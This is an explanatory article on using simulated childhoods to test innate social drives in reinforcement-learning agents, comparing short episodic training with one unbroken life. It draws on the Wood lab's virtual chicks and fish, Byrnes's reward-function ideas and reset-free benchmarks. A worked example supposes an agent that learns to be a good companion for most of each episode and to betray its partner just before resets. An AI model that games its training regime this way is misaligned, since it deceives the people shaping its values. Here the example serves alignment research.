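# Continual learning over a simulated childhood

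## What is being tested, and what counts as one life

A simulated childhood is an experiment on motives in which researchers build one or more innate social drives into a learning program, give it a virtual body among others, and observe what kind of social creature it becomes. An innate drive is a fixed, built-in rule that turns what an agent senses into reward or another learning signal. Hunger is a familiar example, while social drives concern company, approval or the distress of others. The idea of a simulated childhood comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems motives that people would endorse, and borrows heavily from developmental psychology and the study of animal behaviour.

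A human child's drives operate over one continuous life. The child learns while acting, its surroundings are not reset each morning, and a sister it bit yesterday remembers the bite today. Most simulated agents train in episodes, stretches of interaction that each start from a prepared state, erasing what happened in the last one. Anyone studying what a drive does over a childhood has to decide how much of the child's continuity the simulation must copy.

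### Drives plus experience

The hypothesis behind such experiments comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts life rather like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem consists of mostly fixed rules and issues the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from. Byrnes (2025) writes in *Social drives 1* that the brain has a reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on for dozens of other entries.

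He proposes that suitable innate social drives plus suitable life experience would give a well-meaning artificial mind its prosocial goals and values. He grants that this formula simplifies, but it mainly serves to show that a good upbringing is not enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate homes, and the animals did not turn into human children, because their innate drives were different. The drives also need experience, since a rule that rewards company can teach nothing to an agent that never meets anyone.

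Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 15. Conclusion*, separates how the brain's reward-learning algorithm works from which drives its reward function contains. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on the algorithm and practically none that directly address the contents of the reward function. The reason is practical: an experimenter can study the algorithm in a rat using only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks.

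A complete list of an agent's drives would not be enough to predict what sort of creature they produce. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes the reward function, which is built in and scores what happens, from the value function, which the agent learns and uses to judge plans in advance. Learning pulls the value function towards the reward function, but the two can differ. For example, many people refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but they act on their value function, which gives the plan of taking it a low score. Because an agent acts on learned motives, which depend on the life it has led as well as on its reward function, the direct way to find out what a drive does is to simulate the life and observe the result.

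*Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, by a small team from Hamburg, describes a toy world with a simple learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts to build into it. The team hoped to show that a few instincts can shape prosocial behaviour in groups, and that agents with instincts train faster than agents without them. The project was just starting, so these aims are no evidence for the hypothesis. The neuroscience is also unsettled. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a researcher sympathetic to Byrnes calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

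### How a simulated agent learns from a drive

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which DeepMind (2022) describes as a form of trial and error. At each step, one cycle of observing and acting, the agent takes in an observation, such as the pixels from a camera on its head, and outputs an action. The mapping from observations to actions is its policy, and a neural network stores the policy in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Learning consists of adjusting the weights so that the agent collects more reward. In the standard notation the agent tries to raise its return,

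G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

A drive supplies the reward r. For example, a researcher who wants to reward being near a familiar partner might write r = f × (1 − d/10), where d is the distance to the partner in metres, up to ten, and f is a familiarity score between 0 and 1. Two metres from an old companion (f = 1), the agent receives 0.8 per step. Two metres from a near-stranger (f = 0.1), it receives 0.08. The formula stays fixed, but the familiarity score changes because the agent has to learn from its camera images whom it has met before, and it keeps that knowledge in its weights.

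Byrnes expects human social drives to depend on learned material far more than this toy model does. He calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, and he argues that human social drives are not behaviorist. For example, someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels the pleasure at that moment, though nothing outside has changed. A drive like that takes its input from the learner's own concepts, so an intervention that erases those concepts also changes the reward the drive produces, even if the reward rule stays the same.

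*Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021) describes an experiment of nearly this design. The agents had bodies modelled on newborn birds and a camera with 96 × 96 pixels, and in the simplest version a group was raised together in a bare white chamber. Each step forwards carried a penalty of 0.001, and each step backwards a penalty of 0.01. All positive reward came from curiosity. Part of each agent's network, the world model, learned to predict how the agent's view would change after each action, and the size of the error became the reward. Groupmates were the least predictable things in the chamber, so the agents had a reason to seek them out. The agents spread apart to explore early in training and later drew together.

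None of those agents had a rule about company, so sociable behaviour can appear without a social drive. This complicates tests of social drives. A sound test therefore needs a comparison group with the same rearing condition (the environment and company in which an agent develops before the test) but without the drive being tested.

### Four things a reset can restore

Talk of "resetting" a simulation runs together four operations. A designer can perform any of them without the others.

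| Reset of | What it erases | What can outlast it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Moved objects, eaten food, injuries, positions | Everything the agent has learned |
| Short-term memory | The agent's running record of recent steps | Skills and habits in the weights |
| Network weights | Some or all of the agent's learning | The state of the room, and what other agents remember |
| Partners | Their memory of the agent, or the partners themselves if strangers replace them | The agent's own learned responses to them |

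Many agents have a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and serves as a short-term memory of recent events. Clearing this activity doesn't change the weights, much as a person may forget the past hour and still know how to ride a bicycle. In most training set-ups, the end of an episode clears the short-term memory and also resets the world and the partners, so the term "world reset" normally covers relationships as well as objects. But a designer could reset the room and leave the partner's memory intact, so that a sister who was angry before the reset is still angry after it.

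Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) discuss how world resets affect learning in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, which covers long-lived learning agents in general rather than childhood in particular. They point out that a reset can refill supplies, undo changes the agent made, or rescue it from a bad situation, and so cut the link between what the agent did and what it later observes. If the agent gets no sign that a reset has happened, the world may even seem to follow no consistent rules, as when a food source it had exhausted reappears.

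They also give a test for episode boundaries. A boundary matters if the agent or its learning algorithm relies on it as a signal, or if the accompanying reset restores an earlier state, lets the learner sample the same situation repeatedly, or erases consequences. Otherwise it only affects how the run is recorded. A lifetime is one uninterrupted run in which nobody restarts the world or the learner from outside, so an agent whose long run is logged as five hundred files has still had one lifetime.

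### A thousand first meetings

Meinert and colleagues treat learning online (updating while acting) and living without episodes as separate conditions, neither of which implies the other.

Agent A has the nearness drive and shares a room with partner B. Training consists of 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, each beginning with a world reset. A's weights are never reset, so A learns continuously for a million steps. At step 900 of episode 400, A shoves B aside and eats B's food. B's short-term memory holds the event, and B starts to keep its distance, which reduces A's nearness reward. The episode ends a hundred steps later, and the next one begins with the food back, B at its starting place, and B's short-term memory blank.

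The learning signal that updates A's weights after this theft includes only the food and about a hundred steps of reduced company, because the episode then ends. Some algorithms add an estimate of the reward that would have followed if the episode had continued. That estimate can include penalties A has experienced within an episode, such as being shunned a few hundred steps after an early offence, but not penalties that take more than 1,000 steps to arrive, because A has never experienced one.

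If B also learns and keeps its weights between episodes, part of the history survives. Over hundreds of episodes, B may become warier of A. But that wariness is a habit averaged over many thefts, and A faces it at the start of every episode, however A behaved in the last one. A cannot patch up a quarrel from episode 400 in episode 401. Even after a million steps, the learner has had no relationship longer than a thousand steps.

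The reverse is also possible. A designer could run the room and B without a break while re-initialising A's weights every thousand steps. The world would then be continuous, but a new learner would start in it each time.

How much harm the resets do depends on the drive. Curiosity of the kind Lee and colleagues used gives its reward at the very next step, so it seems to lose nothing at an episode boundary. The nearness drive still works across world resets if the same recognisable B returns each time, because the familiarity score is stored in A's weights. If a new-looking partner replaces B in every episode, A has only a thousand steps to become familiar with each one, and the experiment barely tests the drive. Resets do even more harm to a drive for a good reputation, because it needs partners who remember A.

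### Troubles of a long life

Without resets, experience arrives as a single stream that changes over time, and the learner cannot return to earlier situations at will. Four terms describe the difficulties that may result.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through learning something new. An agent that learned to read B's signals and then spent a long time with other partners might be unable to read them when it meets B again. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Meinert and colleagues describe the two as opposite failures, and an agent can have either.

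Non-stationarity is change over time in the rules, partners or data the agent learns from. A partner who is also learning causes non-stationarity even if the room never changes, and the partner may be changing in response to the agent.

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an experience has a larger lasting effect than it would at another time. A critical period is the strict form, in which nothing later can make up for a missed experience. Lee and colleagues gave their agents a critical period for learning, by analogy with the way animals acquire social preferences.

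### Which continuities does the test need?

It is not yet clear which of these continuities (of weights, memory, world and partners) a test of a social drive needs, or for how long. Nobody can yet find out by running the ideal version of the test and comparing other versions with it. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they would want in a lifelong learner, including lasting memory and the ability to keep learning without losing useful skills, and they know of no published evaluation that shows one agent with all ten.

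Researchers who favour short episodes hold that a learner which keeps its weights can acquire real social behaviour across many brief lives. For example, Lee et al., in *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got imprinting from agents that grew up together. These researchers also hold that digital twin experiments, which copy the rearing and test conditions of a real animal study, can check the result against the animal. The opposing view is that a social drive works through lasting relationships and consequences that are never undone, so only one unbroken childhood tests it fairly. Byrnes starts from a third position, that an agent that never stops learning will mostly settle into whatever suits its drives and its adult surroundings, so the form of its childhood matters much less than either camp supposes.

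## The case for short episodic training

The effect of a drive has to be measured by comparing groups of agents, because two agents with the same drive and the same room start from different random weights, meet different events, and can turn out quite differently. Short episodes make these comparisons practical. They take little compute, return every agent to a known starting state, and let an experimenter change one thing, such as the agent's company or the strength of a reward, while holding the rest fixed.

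Besides being convenient, short runs have produced some results that resemble social development. Most of the evidence comes from Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, which raises newborn animals under controlled conditions, raises virtual animals in copies of those conditions, and compares the two.

### Ten agents in a white chamber

Lee and colleagues' bird-like agents, whose only positive reward came from curiosity, are the simplest case. Ten of them shared a chamber 60 metres on each side. Each had its own network with its own random starting weights, and each trained for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The program moved the agents to random positions at the start of every episode but did not reset their weights, so each agent learned for a million steps.

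The reward at each step had two parts:

R = (cost of the movement) + 0.1 × (prediction error)

The agent received no penalty for standing still. Its world model compressed each image into 128 numbers, called features, and predicted those rather than raw images. Another part of the model had to use two successive sets of features to work out which action the agent had taken between them. This steered the features towards representing things that the agent's movements affect.

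The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, began at 0.001 and fell linearly to zero by the end of training. An encounter in episode 100 could thus change an agent about nine times as much as a similar encounter in episode 900. Lee and colleagues then froze the weights and ran 50 test episodes of 2,000 steps without reward.

The nearest neighbour index measures grouping. It is the distance from each agent to its closest neighbour at every step, averaged over the group and the episode, then divided by the average distance that random scattering would give. For n agents scattered over an area A, that distance is roughly ½√(A/n), or about 9.5 metres for ten agents in the white chamber. An index of 1 means no grouping, a value near 0 means a tight cluster, and a value above 1 means that the agents keep apart. The trained agents scored 0.22, which puts neighbours about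 two metres apart, or roughly one body's width. Untrained agents that moved at random scored about 0.85.

The agents still grouped together under lighting they had never seen in training. Grouping also occurred in a more natural setting, a grassy field with trees and mountains where the agents lived inside a circular fence 21 metres across. Lee and colleagues' most important comparison was between ten agents that grew up together there for 1,200 episodes and ten that grew up without groupmates. Both sets were then tested in groups. The agents reared with groupmates scored 0.40. Those reared without them scored 1.19, slightly more spread out than chance, and largely ignored the others. With the same drive, body and learning rule, agents became sociable or indifferent depending on how they were reared.

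These figures need some care because the significance tests treat each test episode as a separate observation. They compare many episodes of one trained group with many episodes of random movement, which shows that this group clustered reliably but not how often a new group, starting from other random weights, would do the same. A further experiment partly addresses this. Lee and colleagues trained new groups with smaller and larger networks, sharper and blurrier vision, and weaker and stronger curiosity. Every variant grouped except one with the strength of curiosity cut to 0.01, a tenth of its usual value. Those agents did no better than random movers.

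The last experiment in the series concerned imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to something it sees early in life. One agent grew up alone in a smaller chamber with an object that moved at random. Lee and colleagues then placed the agent between that object and another that differed only in colour or only in shape. For every object they tried, the agent spent significantly more than half its time with the familiar one.

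### Virtual zebrafish

A grouping score is hard to interpret without an animal to compare it with. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) simulated an earlier study in which biologists raised zebrafish for several months among companions of one of two pigment types. When later given a choice, the real fish preferred the pigment they had grown up with, whatever their own colour. The simulation raised four orange fish in one small white cup and four blue fish in another, again with curiosity as the reward. Training again lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so a million steps replaced the months of real rearing. With the weights frozen, each fish then started 1,000 trials in the middle of a tank, between a shoal of eleven orange fish and a shoal of eleven blue ones.

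On average, the virtual fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, where chance would give 50%. That average describes none of them well, since five of the eight spent more than 90% of their time there and the other three only 55 to 63%. All eight preferences were statistically significant, but with 1,000 trials per fish, even a slight preference can be significant.

According to the later paper by the same team, real zebrafish spent about 62% of their time with the familiar group. The three virtual fish that look like weak results therefore behaved most like the animals, while the five that look like successes preferred their own colour too strongly. An experimenter who checked only whether a preference appeared, and not how strong it was, would count all eight as a match.

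In the later and larger paper, *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), McGraw, Lee and Wood repeated the colour choice with four versions of curiosity. The versions differ in what the agent has to predict, and the preference appeared with all four. In the controls they added, fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference, as did most fish with the curiosity reward cut from 1.0 to 0.001.

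The main addition was a comparison with how real fish develop. Biologists had tracked young zebrafish for about three weeks and found that pairs swam closer together as they matured. McGraw and colleagues trained twenty virtual fish for 2,000 episodes, or two million steps, and saved a copy of every network at 20 equally spaced points. They treated each copy as one day of the real fish's development and gave it the same tests. The distance between virtual fish fell over training, as it had between real ones.

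The biologists had also fitted a simple rule to the way fish turn. For a fish with N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability of turning towards the first side is

P = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

where p is the share of the time in which the fish attends to company. In that time it heads for another fish picked at random, and otherwise it turns left or right as if by the toss of a coin. With two fish on one side and one on the other, a fish with p = 0.54 turns towards the pair about 59% of the time. In real zebrafish p rose from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. In the virtual fish it rose too, and it ended at least as high as in the adults under every version of curiosity.

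This is the best evidence that a short run can follow the course of a development as well as reach its end point. The evidence on pace is weaker, because nothing in the simulation ties 100,000 steps to a day. The matching lines up the first saved copy with the first day and the last with the last. A learning rate that falls to zero also flattens the curve late in training, whatever the fish are learning. The virtual fish also differed from real fish in some details. When the other side was empty, real fish turned towards three companions no more often than towards one, whereas virtual fish favoured the three. Virtual fish swam mostly in front of or behind each other, while real fish also swam side by side. McGraw and colleagues attribute this to their fish having one camera at the front, whereas a zebrafish has an eye on each side.

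### Chicks against machines

The fish studies involved few subjects, but a companion experiment used enough to measure how often the method fails. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose that a machine learns like a newborn animal only if it behaves like one when raised and tested the same way. Their chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week in a chamber where a screen showed one object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks then chose between that object and a blank screen, and later between the object seen from new angles and an unfamiliar one.

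Pak and colleagues built the chamber in a game engine and raised 312 machines in it, 26 for each combination of three kinds of curiosity and four rearing conditions. They trained each machine for the usual 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, then froze its weights. Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the machines did. The chicks spent 88% of their time by the imprinted object and the machines 59%, and machines with one of the three kinds of curiosity did no better than chance. The gap was wider when the objects were shown from new angles, with 87% of chicks and 5% of machines recognising theirs. Another 21% of machines went to the wrong object, which in most trials was closer, pixel for pixel, to the original view than the right object was from its new angle.

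This result favours short training in one respect, because only a method that can raise 312 machines can show that about two in three fail to imprint. Lee and colleagues found successes for every object in their imprinting experiment, with no sign of such a failure rate. The reason the machines failed is less clear. Pak and colleagues matched the chamber, object and test for chicks and machines, and looked for the explanation in the learning machinery. But the chicks watched their object for a week without a break, while the machines were moved to a new random spot every thousand steps. All 312 machines were trained in episodes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the learning rule from the effect of the resets.

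Wood writes in *Solving the origins of knowledge* that he would like to turn comparisons of this kind into an open contest. His model is the competition that for decades scored computer predictions of protein shapes against shapes found in the laboratory. Any such contest would need trials that many laboratories can repeat exactly, and short episodes are far easier to repeat than a single long life.

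### Learning that stops

Every test described so far used frozen weights. Lee and colleagues write that their agents would not imprint if they kept learning, because a curious agent that is still learning keeps looking for things it cannot yet predict. McGraw and colleagues reach the same view of their fish, and in 2024 they name company and the end of learning as the two conditions for social behaviour to arise from curiosity.

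A curious agent is rewarded for surprise, and a groupmate becomes less surprising as the agent's world model learns its habits. Once something else in the room is more rewarding, an agent that can still learn will gradually turn to that instead. Freezing the weights before then preserves the preference for the groupmate, so at test the agent still acts on it even though the reward has gone.

The Wood group defends the freeze by analogy with animals, many of which form attachments early and then become slower to change them. McGraw and colleagues point out that artificial networks have no such window, so an experimenter has to impose one. The analogy holds only for attachment. A chick that has finished imprinting still learns where the food is and which sibling pecks, whereas a frozen agent learns nothing, so it is a poor model of an animal that keeps its attachments but changes in other ways.

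The fading is specific to curiosity and need not affect a social drive that keeps rewarding company however well the agent knows its companions. An experimenter testing such a drive could leave learning on and might still see a lasting preference. The Wood experiments lend only limited support to this possibility. Another set of virtual fish, on a simulated seafloor, did gather early in training, while they were still learning. But the learning rate in these runs fell steadily towards zero, and the tests of imprinting and colour preference all came after learning had ended. The experiments show what habits a million or two steps can produce, but not whether those habits would survive another million.

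### A control for claims about social drives

The virtual fish, like the bird-like agents, had no rule about grouping together. McGraw and colleagues call their 2023 result an "existence proof" that social grouping can come from general-purpose learning, and suggest that evolution would not have needed to discover special mechanisms for it. Wood extends the claim to the origins of core mental skills in general.

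The existence proof that agents can cluster out of curiosity alone is sound, and those agents provide the comparison group needed to test a social drive. Researchers should credit a drive for nearness only with what it adds, such as stronger grouping, grouping that lasts while learning continues, or a preference for one companion over another of the same colour. Short episodes take little compute, so researchers can run the comparison group every time.

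Showing that a simulated agent does not need an innate drive for company is only weak evidence that animals lack one. McGraw and colleagues (2024) concede that they have shown their ingredients to be sufficient but not necessary, so another mechanism, such as an innate drive, might produce the same behaviour in a real fish. The imprinting agent of Lee and colleagues attached itself to a randomly moving object because movement was the interesting thing in an empty room. Real chicks also imprint on objects on a screen, so the comparison is fair at this early stage. But a curious agent should lose interest in a perfectly predictable companion, while an agent with a drive for company should not. Telling the two apart requires familiar partners and agents that can still change how they respond to them.

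### Several instincts at once

The Wood laboratory studies how much social behaviour arises without a social drive. The aintelope project, a small Hamburg team with a list of more than 60 candidate instincts, instead builds the drives in. It planned to test simple instincts quickly in a toy world, see which ones shape behaviour, and drop the rest, because it considered a fast failure in a small simulation more useful than a large untested theory.

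In early 2024 aintelope published a status report on its first year and a half. Volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when a grant from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit research funder, began paying two members for six months. The team had improved its simulated savanna, made heatmaps of reward, started on agents with several instincts at once and run experiments on faster learning. It reported no measurements from those experiments, and no finding on whether a few instincts produce prosocial behaviour in a group. The project therefore shows only that a team can start testing drives in short runs with little money.

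*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) sets out safety benchmarks in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. Some test homeostasis, which means keeping a need at the right level, so an agent should stop eating when it is full. Others put several agents and several objectives into one world. The benchmarks test an agent's motives and provide no evidence about childhood, but they bear on a weakness of the virtual fish. McGraw and colleagues suspect that their fish were too sociable because curiosity was their only drive, whereas a real fish also gets hungry and cold. If so, a drive tested alone in a short run will tend to look stronger than it would in a creature with competing needs. An experimenter can correct that by adding the other needs, without lengthening the episode.

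### What a distance can measure

These experiments measure all social behaviour by an agent's position, using an index of spacing, the share of time spent near a shoal or a choice of side. These are good measures of grouping and imprinting, which appear within days or weeks of birth in the animals concerned and consist largely of approaching and staying near others.

Trust involves giving something up now because of how a partner has behaved before, while loyalty involves staying with a particular partner when a better offer appears. In the colour test, each virtual fish grew up with three companions and then chose between shoals of eleven, so it was choosing a familiar colour rather than showing loyalty to particular partners. In the chamber of Lee and colleagues, the ten agents all looked alike, so an agent had little chance to learn who was who.

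Supporters of short episodes can reply that the remedy is a better task, with episodes that outlast the slowest consequence the drive depends on. For many behaviours, that may not be very long. The discount factor strengthens this reply. Lee and colleagues and McGraw and colleagues both set it at 0.99, at which a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of the same reward now. Their agents would have given almost no weight to anything beyond the end of an episode even if it had continued, so the resets hid very little that the agents were trained to value.

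By the same arithmetic, an agent in a test of trust would need a discount factor of about 0.9999 to care about a quarrel 10,000 steps later. That factor gives a reward 10,000 steps away 37% of its present value. The agent would also need episodes several times longer than 10,000 steps to experience the quarrel, the coldness that follows and perhaps the reconciliation. Its partners would have to look different from one another and remember what it did. An experimenter who keeps lengthening episodes to include slower consequences will eventually no longer be running short ones.

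## The case for one unbroken childhood

Longer episodes do not remove the main objection to episodes. An agent can live through a quarrel and its consequences in an episode of 50,000 steps, but its partners treat it as a stranger when the next episode starts. People who argue for one unbroken childhood think this reset spoils the test. A social drive rewards an agent according to its relationships, such as who knows it, who avoids it and who lets it near the food. In a continuous life, those relationships result from the agent's own conduct. After a reset, the drive follows the same rule, but the experimenter has arranged the relationships. The motives the agent learns then reflect the reset schedule as well as the drive.

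### A betrayal, with and without a reset

Suppose that agents A and B forage together and usually share what they find. A's drive gives it a reward of 0.8 per step while B stays close and nothing while B keeps away. One day B helps A open a box of food and A runs off with all of it, for a single reward of 200. B remembers this and avoids A for the next 5,000 steps. The discount factor is 0.9999.

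In an unbroken life, the betrayal costs A this much lost company:

0.8 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁴⁹⁹⁹) = 0.8 × (1 − γ⁵⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) ≈ 3,150

The gain was 200, so an agent that learns from a few such episodes of coldness should come to leave B its share.

Now suppose the experimenter restores the room and B's memory every 1,000 steps, and the learning algorithm ignores everything after the end of an episode. If A cheats at step 900, only 100 cold steps remain, and the lost company comes to about 80. A gains more than that by cheating, and the gain exceeds the loss at any point in roughly the last 250 steps. If A can tell how late it is, perhaps from its own hunger, it can learn to be a good companion for the first three quarters of every episode and to steal during the rest.

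Algorithms that estimate the reward beyond the boundary make the opposite error and overestimate the loss. A has never seen B's coldness end, so it treats the coldness as permanent, and its estimate of the lost reward rises to 8,000. A then behaves well, but only because it expects quarrels never to heal.

The two lives differ most in whether A can learn to make amends. Suppose bringing B food would shorten the coldness from 5,000 steps to 2,000. In the unbroken life, this saves A about 1,700, so A has a reason to learn to do it. In the episodic life, the coldness outlasts the episode whether A brings food or not, so no version of the algorithm can learn that making amends works. An observer of the episodic run might conclude that a drive for company produces agents that never make amends, although the drive was the same in both runs.

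The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how long B remembers. If B forgave within 50 steps, A would learn nearly the same thing from both lives.

### Conditions for a single life

Meinert and colleagues make the general version of this argument, asking for continuous learning without task labels or resets.

A task label is any outside signal that indicates which problem the agent faces or when the problem has changed. It helps the agent choose its behaviour, and it can also trigger the learning algorithm to consolidate what it has learned. In a simulated childhood, a tone that announced each new playmate would be a task label. A child gets no such signal when a friend turns unfriendly and has to notice the change for itself. A childhood without task labels can still include instructions, since a parent's request is an ordinary part of life.

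The ban on resets protects consequences and also knowledge that has no use when the agent acquires it. Meinert and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. An agent starts with food and water reserves of 100 each, which fall by 0.1 per step and bring a penalty only below zero. Eating a salty bean raises the food reserve by 10 and lowers the water reserve by 10 ten steps later. The agent can carry one bean, so it can pick up a hydrating bean before it eats a salty one. Its early experiments with beans carry almost no penalty, and what it learns becomes useful a thousand steps later, when the reserves run out. An agent restarted every 1,000 steps would never run short of food or water unless it gorged on salty beans, so it would learn nothing from hunger. Meinert and colleagues propose the game as a benchmark but have not yet compared agents on it.

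The third condition, learning throughout, rules out the usual practice of training a network and then using it with fixed weights. The virtual birds and fish met only one of the three conditions, the absence of task labels.

Meeting all three conditions would still not make an agent care about its distant future. For a choice that the agent cannot take back, Meinert and colleagues show that a discounting agent prefers a benefit B now over avoiding a penalty C after d steps whenever

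B > γᵈC

They also point out that γ can stand for the chance that life continues for another step. Under that reading, the virtual fish, whose γ was 0.99, behaved as if they had an average of 100 steps left to live.

Advocates of a single childhood also see a problem with tuning. Researchers commonly try many settings, such as learning rates, over complete runs and keep the best. An agent with only one life could not have had that information. If a team raises twenty agents under twenty settings and reports the one that turned out kind, it has used information from twenty childhoods to choose that agent's settings.

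Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that they have not yet seen demonstrated together in one agent, and the three conditions make up only the first. Others include giving credit to actions whose results come much later and weighing immediate gains against delayed harms. They allow that existing methods may fully satisfy individual properties and that an agent might learn continually without all ten. Still, their claim suggests that nobody has yet shown an agent equipped for the unbroken childhood that this camp proposes.

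The gap is widest on the social side. Meinert and colleagues review nineteen benchmarks and class five as reset-free or continuing, but none of the five measures a lasting relationship between agents. Melting Pot, the only benchmark on their list that centres on social dilemmas, places agents among unfamiliar partners, but in episodes and with fixed weights.

### What happens when the resets stop

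Robotics researchers want fewer resets because in a real laboratory somebody has to put the object back each time. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) begins by testing a standard learning algorithm on a simulated cheetah that has to run and a simulated fish that has to swim to a target. Both performed much worse when resets were reduced from one every 1,000 steps to one every 200,000.

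The learning algorithm caused part of the trouble. It estimates the value of each situation partly from its own estimate for the next one, so a long stretch without an end creates a long chain of estimates that depend on each other. Sharma and colleagues shortened the chain by treating every thousandth step as final when they calculated the updates, while the simulation continued without a reset. This solved the problem for the cheetah but not for the fish. The cheetah can always run further, but a fish that has reached its target has to leave it before it can practise reaching it again, and without resets nothing moves it away.

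Much of social life resembles the fish's problem. In one unbroken life, an agent meets each partner for the first time only once, and it must fall out with somebody before it can practise reconciliation. Resets have the advantage of making such rare events common, and supporters of a continuous childhood have to accept far fewer examples of each.

Sharma and colleagues then built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks in which resets come only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. For comparison, they reset another learner roughly a thousand times as often. The table gives the final scores, averaged over five runs, on the three tasks where the maximum is 1.

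| Task | Frequent resets | Rare resets, ordinary learner | Rare resets, learner that also practises undoing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug to a marked place | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Closing a door | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a peg | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learner in the last column trains a second policy that returns the world to its starting position, so it learns to close the door as well as open it. On the easier tasks, this made up for the missing resets. None of the methods built for rare resets made real progress on the peg task or on a kitchen task with several appliances.

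To find out why, Sharma and colleagues compared where the robots spent their time. Frequent resets kept them near the starting position and the goal. When the robots were left alone, their own behaviour took them to places where they could learn little. The gripper drifted into the corners of the table, the peg jammed around the goal box, and a walking robot wandered away from the places it was supposed to reach.

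The same experiments contain some of the best evidence for unbroken training. On the mug task, Sharma and colleagues tested the finished policies from random starting positions instead of the usual ones. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two policies trained with rare resets lost 14.3% and 2%. An agent that always starts from a prepared state may learn to cope only with that state, and a simulated child that has met its siblings only in their starting places and in a neutral mood may have the same weakness. However, this is one task with five runs per method, and it involves handling a mug, not interacting with people.

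Reward collected over a lifetime was a poor guide to final skill. The ordinary learner earned the most lifetime reward on two of the six tasks, which Sharma and colleagues attributed to its incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward. A nearness drive gives an agent the same incentive to stay beside its partner. Anyone scoring a simulated childhood would need to test what the agent can do when circumstances change, because it could earn a high total reward just by staying there.

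Later methods have improved on these results. The policy-switching method in *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) learned faster and had better aggregate performance on EARL than any other reset-free method. That comparison covers only methods without frequent resets, so it does not show that the gap to frequently reset learners has closed.

Human children are rescued too. A parent lifts the child out of the corner and puts the toys back in the box, and nobody loses their memory. Sharma and colleagues model occasional rescue as a small probability ε that the world returns to its starting state at each step, so help comes on average every 1/ε steps. In ordinary training ε is between 0.001 and 0.01, and with a human visit every few hours or days it would be about one in 100,000 to one in a million. A simulated caregiver could free a stuck infant at a similar rate without disrupting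 any relationship. The caregiver would then be part of the rearing condition, so the experimenter would have to give the comparison group one as well.

### Worlds that never restart

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses no resets. Its agent gathers mushrooms on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and it sees only the squares near it. In one experiment, two regions contain mushrooms that look alike, but only one region at a time is worth harvesting. The good region changes every 250,000 steps without notice. Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, each ran for 10 million steps in 30 independent runs. Both fell well short of a search program that could see the whole grid and every reward. PPO also got steadily worse as the regions kept switching, a sign of lost plasticity.

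They then froze some of the agents halfway through. Performance dropped, because a frozen agent could forage well only in whichever region had been good when it was frozen. This matters for testing simulated animals with frozen weights. In a changing world, a frozen agent's behavior reflects what it had most recently adapted to, so freezing it at another time could lead to different behavior.

Memory made the largest difference. Giving the agents a running average of their recent rewards as an extra input improved both algorithms. A version of PPO with a recurrent network came very close to the search program, and its performance no longer declined. It still got worse when its learning was frozen, so it was relying on continued learning as well as memory. A partner's grudge resembles the value of a mushroom region, since an agent cannot see either one directly and has to infer it from earlier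 events. If the finding about memory carries over to partners, clearing an agent's short-term memory at every episode boundary removes what it would most need to understand its companions.

The hardest version of the world changes in response to the agent. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, the species dies out and another with a new colour and new rewards takes its place. Every variant of PPO that Tang and colleagues tried stopped improving early in the 10 million steps and never matched the search programs. They also report that nobody has demonstrated successful learning in AgarCL, a recent benchmark modelled on a multiplayer video game. In AgarCL, the world carries on when the agent dies and returns, and the agent faces opponents rather than companions.

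These results weaken the practical case for an unbroken childhood, at least with current algorithms. Suppose an agent with a nearness drive becomes a recluse after ten million steps. The drive may be the cause, but the agent may equally have got stuck in a corner or lost the ability to learn. Such failures have less time to occur in a short run, so its result is easier to attribute to the drive.

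Meinert and colleagues describe a smaller-scale success, a foraging experiment that meets all three of their conditions. One agent learned throughout an uninterrupted run while its rewards changed on a hidden schedule. The agent was alone, and nothing in its world could remember what it had done.

### Growing up in simulated societies

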